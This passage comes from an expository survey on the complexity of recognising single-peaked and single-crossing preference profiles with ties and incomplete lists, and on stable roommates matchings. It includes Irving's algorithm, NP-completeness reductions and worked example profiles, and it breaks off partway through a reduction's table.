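The first agent would have a valley if c were between a and b, and the second would have one if a were between b and c, so b must be in the middle. An order of the items is therefore an axis for the profile exactly when it satisfies all the demands. A polynomial-time method for finding axes would also solve Betweenness in polynomial time.

This proof uses ties, but Bredereck and colleagues show that the problem stays NP-complete without them, even when the options are the agents themselves and acceptance is always mutual. For each requirement that y lie between x and z, they add two agents, with the lists y ≻ x ≻ z and y ≻ z ≻ x. The first list keeps z out of the middle, and the second keeps x out.

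Since acceptance is mutual, x, y and z must also list the new agents. All the original agents rank the new agents they accept in the same fixed order, so we can put the new agents at the right-hand end of the axis in that order without creating valleys. For a Betweenness problem with p demands, the construction adds 2p agents. No agent in this construction lists itself, so the proof does not directly cover narcissistic profiles.

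### The same refusals under two readings

How hard it is to find an axis depends on how we treat unacceptable partners. Suppose every agent submits a list of acceptable partners. If we treat unacceptable partners as tied for last, the lists become complete weak orders, and we can find an axis in O(m²n) time. If we leave them unranked, the same lists are local weak orders, and finding an axis is NP-complete in general.

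The condition is harder to test under the unranked reading, even though it is easier to satisfy. Suppose there are ten options and an agent's list is a ≻ b ≻ c. If the other seven are tied last, a and b must be neighbours on the axis and c must be next to one of them, which is true of about 4% of the possible axes. If the other seven are unranked, the only requirement is that c not lie between a and b, which is true of two-thirds of the axes.

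If we treat unlisted options as tied for last, each list requires certain groups of options to be next to each other on the axis, and we can combine these groups step by step. Treating them as unranked may leave us with many weak restrictions and no clear place to start. Both readings are easy to check if we already know the axis, so the difficulty disappears when there is an obvious candidate, such as room temperature.

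### What one complete strict ranking changes

For local weak orders, Fitzsimmons and Lackner find an axis in O(m³n) time if at least one agent ranks every option strictly. They do this by reducing the problem to 2-SAT. The task in 2-SAT is to make each statement true or false so that a list of conditions holds, where each condition has the form "A or B", and A and B are each a statement or its negation. This takes time proportional to the length of the list.

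Here there is one statement for each ordered pair of options, such as "a is left of b". Exactly one of "a is left of b" and "b is left of a" must be true. If an agent prefers both a and c to b, then b must not lie between them, which gives two conditions:

- b is left of a, or c is left of b.
- a is left of b, or b is left of c.

The first rules out the order a, b, c and the second rules out c, b, a. For each agent we examine every set of three options, which gives the O(m³n) bound.

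These conditions do not explicitly require the answers to fit together into a line, without cycles such as x left of y, y left of z and z left of x. Ruling out cycles directly would take conditions with three statements each, and problems with such conditions are NP-complete in general. The complete strict ranking makes this unnecessary, because it puts one of any three options last, and the conditions already require the other two to be on the same side of that option. In a cycle of three, each option would have one of the others on its left and one on its right.

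The agent with the complete ranking must compare the options in every possible cycle, so a long but incomplete list may not be enough. In a roommates problem where agents don't rank the partners they refuse, one agent who accepts everyone and has no ties would therefore make the profile easy to test. As with weak orders, we can also build such a guiding vote from several agents' lists.

Deciding whether a profile of general partial orders has the structure remains NP-complete even if the profile includes a complete strict ranking. The proof uses Set Splitting, the problem of deciding whether items can be divided into two groups so that no set on a given list lies entirely in one group. Set Splitting is NP-complete even if every set has three items.

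Fitzsimmons and Lackner number the items from 1 to m, treat them as options and add one more option, x. One agent has the complete ranking x ≻ m ≻ m − 1 ≻ … ≻ 1. Each item then lies to the left or right of x, which determines its group, and the numbers on each side must rise towards x.

For each set {i, j, k} with i < j < k, another agent reports only that i ≻ j and x ≻ k. If all three were to the left of x, the order would be i, j, k, x. Both j and k would then lie between i and x, and because i ≻ j and x ≻ k, this would be a u-valley. If all three were to the right of x, the mirror image of this order would also give a u-valley. If the set is split between the two sides, there is no valley. For example, if the only set is {1, 2, 3}, the axis 1 ◁ 2 ◁ x ◁ 3 works, because the second agent's full ranking could be 1 ≻ 2 ≻ x ≻ 3.

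Any local weak order that contains this pattern also contains an ordinary valley among three options. This is why one complete ranking helps with local weak orders but not with all partial orders.

### Finding a row for tie-sensitive preferences

For single-crossing with ties, the choice of definition decides whether finding a row is easy. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues prove that it takes polynomial time for the tie-sensitive condition. One way to see why is to use the consecutive-ones problem again, now with a column for each agent. For each pair of options a and b, we add four rows, with ones for:

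- the agents who prefer a
- the agents who prefer b
- the agents who do not prefer a
- the agents who do not prefer b

If the agents who prefer a to b form an unbroken stretch and so do all the others, those who prefer a must be at one end. The same is true of those who prefer b. As we saw earlier, having each group at one end is equivalent to the tie-sensitive condition. The table has 2m(m − 1) rows and n columns, so the test takes O(m²n) time.

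The argument never uses the transitivity of indifference, so it also works for partial orders if agents who do not compare a with b must come between those who prefer a and those who prefer b, as in the 2015 paper's definition.

### Finding a row when indifferent agents can stand anywhere

For the seemingly and possibly single-crossing conditions, deciding whether a suitable row of agents exists is NP-complete even for complete weak orders. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues again use Betweenness, this time with agents as the items. Each demand gets its own three options, and the three agents in the demand rank them so that the agent required to be in the middle must stand between the other two. All other agents are indifferent among these three options.

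Suppose agent 2 must stand between agents 1 and 3, and agent 3 between agents 2 and 4. The profile is as follows, where every agent also prefers a, b and c to d, e and f:

| Agent | Options for the first demand | Options for the second demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ≻ b ≻ c | d ~ e ~ f |
| 2 | b ≻ a ≻ c | d ≻ e ≻ f |
| 3 | c ≻ b ≻ a | e ≻ d ≻ f |
| 4 | a ~ b ~ c | f ≻ e ≻ d |

Agents 2 and 3 prefer b to a, while agent 1 prefers a, so agent 1 cannot stand between them. Agents 1 and 2 prefer b to c, while agent 3 prefers c, so agent 3 cannot stand between those two. Agent 2 must therefore stand between agents 1 and 3. Agent 4 is indifferent between a, b and c, so these options don't restrict where it stands. The options d, e and f work in the same way for the second demand, so the only possible row is 1, 2, 3, 4 or its reverse.

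The construction would not work under the tie-sensitive condition. Agent 4 is indifferent between a and b, so it would have to stand between agent 1, who prefers a, and agents 2 and 3, who prefer b. A demand that does not mention agent 4 would then restrict its place in the row.

In this construction, the number of levels in each ranking grows with the number of demands, so the result does not conflict with the polynomial-time method for approval ballots, which have only two levels. But the 2015 paper shows that the problem remains NP-complete even if each tie contains at most two options.

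### Refusals can take the place of ties

Bredereck and colleagues adapt this proof to incomplete lists without ties. An agent whom a demand does not mention leaves out that demand's three options. The options are now agents too, so each demand adds three agents, who accept exactly the agents that the demand mentions and all rank them in the same order. Finding a row is therefore NP-complete for strict but incomplete lists, as is finding an axis.

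Without ties, the tie-sensitive and possibly single-crossing conditions, as Bredereck and colleagues define them, are the same, so their result covers both. This is consistent with the polynomial-time result for tie-sensitive preferences because the two papers differ in how they treat agents who do not compare a pair. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues require these agents to stand in the middle, which gives the consecutive-ones method enough information. Bredereck and colleagues ignore them for that pair, so they can stand anywhere.

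The difficulty of the test also depends on how we interpret refusals. If we tie unacceptable partners last, the tie-sensitive condition becomes easy to test, though many natural profiles fail it. Testing the possibly single-crossing condition remains NP-complete if agents may also have ties among acceptable partners. If they may not, the lists become top orders, and Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues left open how hard it is to find a row for them.

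### When we know who stands at the end

Finding a row becomes easy if we know one agent at an end who ranks all the options strictly. Call them agent 1. If agent i agrees with agent 1 about some pair of options and agent j disagrees, then i must stand before j. We collect these requirements and look for an order that satisfies them all, which takes polynomial time. If the requirements form a cycle, no row with agent 1 at the end works.

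Any order that satisfies the requirements is seemingly single-crossing. A violation would require an agent who disagrees with agent 1 about some pair to come before one who agrees, and the requirements rule this out. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues prove the result for top orders and then break the remaining ties. Copying the nearest strict opinion, as described earlier, breaks these ties for all weak orders, so the method works for them too.

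If we do not know which agent is at the end, we can try each one, with every way of breaking that agent's ties. For 40 agents who each leave three options tied last, this takes 40 × 6 = 240 attempts. The number of attempts grows quickly with the size of the ties, but we only have to break the ties of the agent at the end. An agent with at most k tied pairs and no larger ties requires at most 2ᵏ attempts.

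A complete strict ranking by an agent elsewhere in the row is less useful. For top orders, the 2015 paper gives a polynomial-time method that works if some agent has such a ranking and every option is some agent's favourite. Narcissistic roommates meet the second condition because each agent ranks itself first. So if refused partners are tied last and nobody has ties among acceptable ones, searching for a row takes polynomial time when at least one agent accepts everyone.

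### Partial orders on a given row

For partial orders, Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues could not determine how hard it is to test whether a profile is possibly single-crossing even on a given row. They give a method that takes O(m²n(m + n)) time under two conditions:

- Among any three options, each agent compares at least two.
- For every pair of options, at least one agent compares them.

These conditions allow the problem to be written as 2-SAT, with one variable for each missing comparison. By the first condition, at most two of the three comparisons among any three options are missing, so each clause that rules out a cycle needs at most two variables.

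The second condition does the same for switches along the row. Suppose we know that agent 5 prefers a to b. Then an agent before agent 5 and an agent after agent 5 cannot both prefer b to a, which is again a condition on two agents at a time. If no agent had compared a with b, we would have to rule out double switches among three agents whose preferences were all unknown.

If a profile breaks the conditions in only a few places, we can try every way of filling in the comparisons there. The running time then grows exponentially with the number of such places, but only polynomially with the size of the profile.

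### The cases side by side

The first table covers possibly single-peaked preferences. A guiding vote is a complete strict ranking that either one agent holds or we piece together from several agents.

| Preferences | Axis given | Axis to be found | Axis to be found, with a guiding vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict and complete | O(mn) | O(mn) | O(mn) |
| Top orders | O(mn) | O(m²n) | O(mn) |
| Weak orders | O(mn) | O(m²n) | O(mn) |
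| Local weak orders | polynomial | NP-complete | O(m³n) |
| Partial orders | O(m⁴n) | NP-complete | NP-complete |

For weak orders, the entry O(m²n) also holds under Black's definition, Arrow's and the single-plateaued condition.

Most changes since 2020 concern single-crossing preferences. The 2015 paper listed testing weak orders on a given row as an open case, and Elkind and colleagues still warned in their 2022 survey that fixing the row need not make it easy to test whether a profile is possibly single-crossing. In 2023, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer published a proof that for weak orders we can construct the strict rankings in polynomial time once we know the row. They credit the result to Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues and describe their proof as a streamlined version of the earlier one. Their own method for finding a row covers approval ballots but not top orders.

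For strict and complete rankings, the survey gave a method that takes O(mn log m) time, which Baharav and colleagues reduced to O(mn√(log m)) in 2025. Their method first finds the only row that could be single-crossing, up to reversal, then checks it by counting the pairs of options on which two agents disagree. In a single-crossing row, once an agent disagrees with the first agent on a pair, all later agents do too. So at each step along the row, the number of disagreements with the first agent must rise by exactly the number of pairs on which the two neighbouring agents disagree.

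| Preferences | Single-crossing condition | Row given | Row to be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict and complete | all three | polynomial | O(mn√(log m)) |
| Approval ballots | seemingly or possibly | polynomial | polynomial |
| Top orders | seemingly or possibly | polynomial | left open in 2015 |
| Weak orders | tie-sensitive | polynomial | polynomial |
| Weak orders | seemingly or possibly | polynomial | NP-complete |
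| Incomplete lists without ties, refused options ignored | tie-sensitive or possibly | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Partial orders, missing comparisons in the middle | tie-sensitive | polynomial | polynomial |
| Partial orders | seemingly | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Partial orders | possibly | left open in 2015 | NP-complete |

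## Does a stable matching still exist when agents may be indifferent but accept everyone?

If everyone accepts everyone, a narcissistic and single-peaked profile always has a stable matching, even when the rankings contain ties. This holds for possibly single-peaked preferences, the widest definition, so the ties that can create a majority cycle don't prevent a stable matching. However, ties can allow several stable matchings.

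### Strict rankings without any structure

Gale and Shapley showed that a roommates problem may have no stable matching. Donald Knuth then asked for a polynomial-time method of finding one when it exists, though he thought the problem might be NP-complete. Irving (1985), in *An Efficient Algorithm for the “Stable Roommates” Problem*, gave a two-phase method for strict rankings.

In phase 1, agents propose to one another in order of preference. Each agent holds the best proposal it has received so far and rejects the others. A rejected agent proposes to the next agent on its list. If everyone rejects some agent, there is no stable matching. Otherwise, each agent ends up holding one proposal, and Irving proves that no stable matching gives it a worse partner than that proposer. It can therefore delete everyone it likes less than that proposer from its list, and they delete it from theirs.

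The table shows the effect on Irving's example with six agents:

| Agent | Original list | After phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 6, 2, 5, 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 6, 3, 5, 1, 4 | 3, 5, 4 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 1, 6, 2 | 5, 2 |
| 4 | 2, 6, 5, 1, 3 | 2, 5 |
| 5 | 4, 2, 3, 6, 1 | 4, 2, 3 |
| 6 | 5, 1, 4, 2, 3 | 1 |

Phase 2 looks for a cycle of agents in which each agent's second remaining choice is the next agent's first. Agents 3 and 4 form such a cycle, because agent 3's second choice is agent 2, who is agent 4's first, and agent 4's second choice is agent 5, who is agent 3's first. Irving proves that if some stable matching gives everyone in the cycle their first choice, another gives none of them their first choice. So if any stable matching exists, at least one remains after we delete all these first choices.

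In the example, agent 3 then proposes to 2 and agent 4 to 5. Every list shrinks to one name, which gives the stable matching {1, 6}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}. In larger problems, phase 2 may need many rounds. If a list becomes empty, there is no stable matching. With 2n agents, the lists contain about 4n² names in total and every round deletes some of them, so the whole method can run in O(n²) time.

Irving also tried the algorithm on random rankings. A stable matching existed in 961 of 1,000 problems with four agents, but in only 138 of 200 problems with 90 agents.

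### Why ties make the problem hard

Irving and Manlove (2002), in *The Stable Roommates Problem with Ties*, observe that a matching is stable in a profile with ties exactly when it is stable after some way of breaking them. Breaking ties keeps every strict preference, so it cannot remove a blocking pair. Conversely, if a matching is stable, we can break each agent's ties in favour of its partner. The agent already strictly preferred anyone it now ranks above its partner, so no blocking pair appears.

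We could therefore run Irving's algorithm on every way of breaking the ties, but there may be too many to check. If 40 agents each have one tie between two others, there are about 1.1 trillion ways to break them. Ronn proved in 1990 that deciding whether a stable matching exists is NP-complete even when everyone accepts everyone. It remains NP-complete when every tie contains only two agents and is at the top of a list.

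Ties cause less trouble in the stable marriage problem, where the agents form two groups and each agent ranks the members of the other group. Chen (2019) explains in *Computational Complexity of Stable Marriage and Stable Roommates and Their Variants* that we can break the ties arbitrarily and still find a stable matching. In the stable roommates problem, how we break them matters. If four agents are each indifferent between the other three, every matching is stable. But we could break their ties to get the profile from the first section, where agents 1, 2 and 3 each most want the next one in a ring and no stable matching exists.

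Irving and Manlove use a similar ring of three agents in a shorter proof of Ronn's theorem. They first show that with ties and incomplete lists, it is NP-complete to decide whether some stable matching gives everyone a partner. To make the lists complete, they add two agents, p′ and p″, for each agent p with an incomplete list. The new lists begin as follows, with all the remaining agents after them in any strict order:

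- p: its original list, then p′, then p″
- p′: p″, then p
- p″: p, then p′

In any stable matching of the enlarged profile, p must have a partner from its original list. If p were matched with p′, then p′ and p″ would form a blocking pair. If p were matched with p″, then p and p′ would form one. If p were matched with someone it likes less than p″, then p and p″ would form one. The enlarged profile therefore has a stable matching exactly when the original has one that includes everyone.

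### One stable matching when rankings are strict

Bartholdi and Trick's 1986 theorem, mentioned in the first section, comes with a simple method for finding the only stable matching of a complete, strict, narcissistic and single-peaked profile. The method pairs two agents who rank each other first after themselves, removes them, and repeats this with the remaining agents until everyone has a partner.

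The matching this method finds is the only stable one. Two agents who rank each other first must be partners in every stable matching, since otherwise they would form a blocking pair. Once they are removed, the same is true of the next such pair. The proof for rankings with ties also shows that such a pair always exists.

### Two neighbours who suit each other best

Suppose the profile is complete, narcissistic and possibly single-peaked. Let an agent's best partners be all those it likes at least as much as any other partner. We can prove that a stable matching exists in five steps:

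1. Each agent's best partners, together with the agent itself, form an unbroken stretch of the axis. This is the interval condition, because they are exactly the options that the agent likes at least as much as one of its best partners. The agent is in this set because it ranks itself first.
2. At least one of each agent's immediate neighbours on the axis is therefore among its best partners. The agent at the left end has a neighbour only on its right, so that neighbour is one of its best partners. Similarly, the right-end agent's left neighbour is one of its best partners.
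3. Going from left to right, take the first agent whose left neighbour is among its best partners. There must be one, because the agent at the right end qualifies. Call this agent j and its left neighbour i. Since i comes before j, i's own left neighbour, if it has one, is not among i's best partners. So j must be, and i and j are each among the other's best partners.
4. Pair i with j and remove both from the profile. Those who remain still rank themselves first, and removing options from an interval leaves an interval of the shorter axis. The profile therefore keeps its structure, and we can repeat the argument until everyone has a partner.
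5. The result is stable. Suppose two agents formed a blocking pair, and consider which of them we removed first. At that point the other was still available, and the agent we removed got one of its best available partners. It cannot strictly prefer the other, which is a contradiction.

Only step 3 uses neighbours to find a pair. Any two agents who are among each other's best partners would do, because step 5 still works. So we can apply the method without knowing the axis. The axis matters only for proving that the method can always continue.

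We can also give a shorter proof using Bartholdi and Trick's theorem. We first break each agent's ties with the bottom-up procedure from the section on single-peaked preferences with ties, which keeps its ranking single-peaked. The agent remains its own favourite because it was not tied for first place. By the theorem, the resulting strict profile has a stable matching, which is also stable in the original profile by Irving and Manlove's observation. But this proof requires us to find an axis first.

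### Several stable matchings

The four-agent profile from the first section shows how ties create a choice. The agents' best partners are as follows:

| Agent | Ranking | Best partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 ≻ 2 ~ 4 ≻ 1 | 2 and 4 |
| 4 | 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 | 3 |

If we go from left to right, agent 3 is the first whose left neighbour is among its best partners, so we pair 2 with 3, which leaves 1 with 4. If we go from right to left, we pair 3 with 4, which leaves 1 with 2. These are the two stable matchings from the first section. The only tie is between agents on opposite sides of agent 3, so uniqueness fails even under Black's definition, which is the narrowest.

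Ties can make every matching stable. For example, four agents who are indifferent between all their possible partners have three stable matchings. According to Elkind and colleagues, ties change the results for complete profiles only in that the stable matching may no longer be unique.

Ties also affect whether a stable matching must be efficient. Bade (2025), in *Roommates with Convex Preferences*, explains that with strict rankings every stable matching is efficient, meaning no other matching is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. If such a matching existed, an agent who gained from it would have a new partner. That partner would also have changed partners and, without ties, would have to gain too, so the two would form a blocking pair in the original matching.

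With ties, the new partner may be indifferent, and then the improvement does not produce a blocking pair. Take this profile, which is possibly single-peaked on the axis 1 ◁ 2 ◁ 3 ◁ 4:

- Agent 1: 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4
- Agent 2: 2 ≻ 1 ~ 3 ≻ 4
- Agent 3: 3 ≻ 1 ~ 2 ~ 4
- Agent 4: 4 ≻ 1 ~ 2 ~ 3

The procedure may pair agent 2 with agent 3, since each is among the other's best partners. Agent 1 is then left with agent 4, its last choice. The matching {1, 2}, {3, 4} would give agent 1 its first choice and leave the other three just as well off. Both matchings are stable, so a stable matching is not always efficient.

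The procedure can also miss stable matchings. If agent 3's ranking changes to 3 ≻ 4 ≻ 2 ≻ 1, the matching {1, 4}, {2, 3} is still stable. Agent 1's best partner is 2 and agent 3's is now 4, but neither 2 nor 4 would gain by switching. The procedure never produces this matching, because it can only pair 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, which gives everyone one of their best partners.

### If the ties are missing answers

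Weak stability suits agents who are really indifferent and would not leave a partner for someone equally good. If the ties instead reflect preferences that nobody has collected, a weakly stable matching may be unstable under the true rankings.

Irving and Manlove therefore recommend super-stability for uncertain preferences. A matching is super-stable if no two agents who aren't matched to each other would each find the other at least as good as their present partner. Such a matching is stable however we break the ties. Their algorithm finds one, or shows that none exists, in O(n²) time for any profile with ties, even one without structure.

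However, a super-stable matching isn't guaranteed to exist. In the four-agent profile with one tie, the only stable matching is {2, 3}, {1, 4} if agent 3 really prefers 2 to 4, and {1, 2}, {3, 4} if it prefers 4. Both possible rankings are single-peaked. No matching is stable in both cases, so we would have to ask agent 3 which of the two it prefers.

### How long the pairing takes

Bredereck and colleagues show that the pairing method finds a stable matching in O(n²) time for complete, narcissistic and single-peaked profiles with ties. One way to achieve this is to track a group for each agent, made up of its most preferred partners among those still available. When no one in the group is left, we move to the next group on the agent's list. Each time an agent enters another's group, we check whether the two are in each other's groups. An agent enters each other agent's group at most once,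 so 40 agents require at most 40 × 39 = 1,560 checks.

Bartholdi and Trick claimed that their algorithm needs O(n) time for strict rankings, and Chen's survey repeats this claim. Bredereck and colleagues correct it with examples on which the algorithm takes time proportional to n².

Reading past partners who are no longer available can take that long. Suppose everyone in the left half of the axis prefers all the agents to its right, nearest first, to all those to its left, and everyone in the right half has the opposite preference. With six agents, the lists are:

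- Agent 1: 2, 3, 4, 5, 6
- Agent 2: 3, 4, 5, 6, 1
- Agent 3: 4, 5, 6, 2, 1
- Agent 4: 3, 2, 1, 5, 6
- Agent 5: 4, 3, 2, 1, 6
- Agent 6: 5, 4, 3, 2, 1

The only stable matching pairs 3 with 4, then 2 with 5, then 1 with 6. If each agent reads down its list to find its partner, agents 3 and 4 read one name each, agents 2 and 5 read three each, and agents 1 and 6 read five each, for a total of 18 names. With 2n agents the total is 2n², or 800 for 40 agents.

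We can match 2n agents with at most 3n comparisons if we already know the axis and can look up any agent's preference between two others in one step. We walk along the axis, comparing only each agent's nearest remaining neighbours, and step back after each removal. But if we start with only the preference lists, building the look-up table alone takes about n² steps.

The O(n²) method also covers complete, narcissistic profiles that are single-crossing, because these are single-peaked too, as we saw earlier. We don't need to find the row of agents, which can be NP-complete when rankings have ties, or even know that the profile has either structure. If the method pairs everyone, the matching is stable by step 5. If it gets stuck on a complete profile, that profile is not both narcissistic and single-peaked, although it may still have a stable matching.

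### Agents who do not rank themselves first

The proof relies on narcissism in step 1. If an agent's favourite is several places away, its immediate neighbours may not be among its best partners, and there may be no two agents who suit each other best. This profile is both single-peaked and single-crossing, and has no ties:

| Agent | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 |
| 2 | 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 4 |
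| 3 | 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 |
| 4 | 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 |

The rankings are single-peaked on the axis 1 ◁ 2 ◁ 3 ◁ 4, and they are single-crossing in the order 1, 3, 4, 2, since only agent 2's ranking differs from the rest. But if everyone accepts everyone, an agent's place in its own ranking has no effect on the matching. If we leave it out, the rankings form the same ring of three with agent 4 in last place, which is Gale and Shapley's example without a stable matching. So the two conditions together do not guarantee a stable matching, even for strict rankings.

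Bade gets a different result by letting agents stay single. An agent's place in its own ranking then shows how much it likes being single, and the agent refuses anyone it ranks below itself. In the table, agents 1 and 2 would then rather be single than matched with anybody, and agent 3 would rather be single than matched with 4. No two agents accept each other, so leaving everyone single is stable.

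For strict single-peaked rankings, Bade proves that a stable matching always exists under this reading, which Chung had already proved in a different way. An agent whose favourite is to its right refuses everyone to its left, because its preference falls from the favourite towards its own position and keeps falling beyond it. Similarly, an agent whose favourite is to its left refuses everyone to its right, and an agent who is its own favourite refuses everyone. Two agents can therefore accept each other only if the left one's favourite is to its right and the right one's favourite is to its left. This divides the agents into two groups, as in the stable marriage problem, where Gale and Shapley proved that a stable matching always exists.

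Bade doesn't consider ties, but the existence result extends to possibly single-peaked rankings. We can break the ties so that every ranking is single-peaked, then find a stable matching for the resulting strict profile. Breaking ties preserves every strict preference, so any agent or pair that objected to this matching under the original rankings would also object under the strict ones.

This does not help when everyone accepts everyone, because at most two agents in Bade's model can do so. An agent who would rather live with anybody than alone ranks itself strictly last, and only the agents at the two ends of a single-peaked axis can be ranked last.

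When all agents accept each other but need not rank themselves first, Irving's algorithm still decides whether a stable matching exists if rankings are strict. With ties, it appears to be open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can do so, even for profiles that are both single-peaked and single-crossing. Bredereck and colleagues' results for structured profiles all assume that agents rank themselves first (narcissism), and Ronn's theorem concerns unrestricted profiles.

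## Does the structure still help when agents may refuse partners?

If everyone accepts everyone, narcissistic and single-peaked preferences guarantee a stable matching. When agents may refuse partners, this guarantee depends on how we treat the options they refuse. If those options are unranked, a stable matching may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete when preferences include ties. If they are tied for last place, a stable matching always exists.

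### Five agents in a ring

Bredereck and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail with the six-agent profile that we used earlier to compare the two readings:

| Agent | List | Most wanted partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ≻ 5 ≻ 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 ≻ 4 ≻ 1 ≻ 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 ≻ 5 | 5 |

If refused options are unranked, the profile is single-crossing in every order of the agents, as we saw, and also single-peaked on the axis 3 ◁ 2 ◁ 1 ◁ 4 ◁ 5 ◁ 6. For example, agent 4 ranks only 3, 4 and 5, which appear in that order on the axis, and it likes the middle one best.

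No matching is stable, because agents 1 to 5 form a ring in which each is the first choice of another. Because five is odd, every matching leaves at least one of them alone or with agent 6. If agent 3 is alone, it forms a blocking pair with agent 4, since 3 is 4's first choice and 3 would rather live with 4 than alone. The same argument works for the other four. If agent 5 lives with agent 6, agents 5 and 1 form a blocking pair, since 5 prefers 1 to 6.

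A ring of three cannot be single-peaked, because each agent would be ranked last by one of the others. The smallest odd ring that can be single-peaked therefore has five agents.

A ring with an even number of agents causes a different problem. In another of Bredereck and colleagues' profiles, agents 2 and 3 refuse each other:

- Agent 1: 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4
- Agent 2: 2 ≻ 4 ≻ 1
- Agent 3: 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 4
- Agent 4: 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1

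The profile is single-peaked on the axis 1 ◁ 2 ◁ 3 ◁ 4 and single-crossing in the order 1, 3, 2, 4. Agent 1's first choice is 2, agent 2's is 4, agent 4's is 3, and agent 3's is 1. These choices form a cycle, and there are two ways to pair every agent with a neighbor in it. The matching {1, 2}, {3, 4} gives agents 1 and 4 their first choices, and {1, 3}, {2, 4} gives agents 2 and 3 theirs. Both are stable, so a profile without ties can have more than one stable matching when agents may refuse partners.

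### One refusal is enough

In the profile with the ring of five, nine of the 15 possible pairs refuse each other. But a stable matching can fail to exist even if only one pair does:

| Agent | List | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 ≻ 5 ≻ 6 | none |
| 2 | 2 ≻ 4 ≻ 5 ≻ 1 ≻ 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 4 ≻ 5 ≻ 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 5 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 6 | none |
| 5 | 5 ≻ 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 6 | none |
| 6 | 6 ≻ 5 ≻ 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 | none |

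When refused options are left unranked, these preferences are narcissistic, single-peaked on the axis 1 ◁ 2 ◁ 3 ◁ 4 ◁ 5 ◁ 6, and single-crossing in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, 6. In every matching, at least one of agents 1 to 5 is again either alone or matched with agent 6, whom all five like least.

If that agent is 1, 2, 3 or 4, it forms a blocking pair with an agent that ranks it first. Agent 3 ranks 1 first, agent 1 ranks 2, agent 4 ranks 3, and agent 5 ranks 4. If that agent is 5, none of the first five ranks it first, and the blocking pair depends on whether agents 2 and 4 live together. If they do not, 2 and 5 form a blocking pair, because 5 is agent 2's second choice. If they do, 4 and 5 form a blocking pair, because 4 prefers 5 to 2.

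The proof for complete lists relied on each agent having an immediate neighbour on the axis among its best partners. Here agent 2 refuses its neighbour 3 and most wants 4, who is on the far side of 3. Agent 3 refuses 2 and most wants 1.

### Without ties, the problem stays easy

If rankings are strict, we can still find out in O(n²) time whether a stable matching exists. Dan Gusfield and Robert Irving extended Irving's algorithm to incomplete lists in 1989, and the extended algorithm doesn't require the preferences to have any structure.

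On the ring of five, the algorithm starts with each agent proposing to its first choice. Agent 5 receives proposals from 1 and 6 and rejects 6, which has nobody else to propose to and stays unmatched. Each of the other five agents now has two names left on its list. In phase 2, the algorithm finds a cycle that includes all five and deletes everyone's first choice. Each agent is the second choice of its first choice, so these deletions also remove everyone's second choice. The lists are then empty, so no stable matching exists.

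When agents may refuse partners, a stable matching can leave some of them unmatched. Glitzner and Manlove (2026), in *Minimax and Preferential Almost-Stable Matchings*, recall an older result that, for strict rankings, the same agents have partners in every stable matching. For example, the six-agent profile that we used earlier to show that single-crossing need not imply single-peakedness has two stable matchings. One pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, the other pairs 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, and both leave agents 5 and 6 unmatched.

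### Ties and refusals together

With both ties and refusals, deciding whether a stable matching exists is NP-complete even if the profile is narcissistic, single-peaked and tie-sensitive single-crossing. Bredereck and colleagues prove this using the Independent Set problem. In that problem, we are given points, some joined by lines, and must decide whether we can choose k points with no two joined. The problem is NP-complete even if no point has more than three lines.

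The proof turns the points and lines into a roommates profile that has a stable matching exactly when we can choose k such points. It uses an odd ring to force a choice and an even ring to record whether we have chosen a point.

The odd rings are groups of five agents. There are k groups of type A and k of type B. In a group of type A, the agents have these lists, each of which also has the agent itself in first place:

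- a₁: a₅ ≻ a₂
- a₂: a₁ ≻ a₃
- a₃: a₂ ≻ a₄
- a₄: a₃ ≻ a₅
- a₅: certain outsiders, all tied ≻ a₄ ≻ a₁

If a₅ does not have one of these outsiders as a partner, the group has a blocking pair for the same reason as the ring of five above. The fifth agent of each group, called its selector, must therefore have an outside partner in every stable matching. In the ring of five, agent 5 could leave with agent 6 but would rather return to agent 1. Here a₅ prefers every outsider on its list to the agents in its own group, so it has no reason to return. The others can then form the pairs {a₁, a₂} and {a₃, a₄}.

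### Ten agents for every point

Each point has its own ring of ten agents, v₁ to v₁₀. They can pair up in two ways, depending on whether we choose the point:

| Agent | List, after itself | Partner if chosen | Partner if not chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | v₁₀, A-selectors, v₂ | an A-selector | v₂ |
| v₂ | v₁, partner for colour 1, v₃ | v₃ | v₁ |
| v₃ | v₂, v₄ | v₂ | v₄ |
| v₄ | v₃, partner for colour 2, v₅ | v₅ | v₃ |
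| v₅ | v₄, v₆ | v₄ | v₆ |
| v₆ | v₅, partner for colour 3, v₇ | v₇ | v₅ |
| v₇ | v₆, v₈ | v₆ | v₈ |
| v₈ | v₇, partner for colour 4, v₉ | v₉ | v₇ |
| v₉ | v₈, v₁₀ | v₈ | v₁₀ |
| v₁₀ | v₉, B-selectors, v₁ | a B-selector | v₉ |

The A-selectors accept v₁ from every point's ring and are indifferent between them. The B-selectors do the same with v₁₀.

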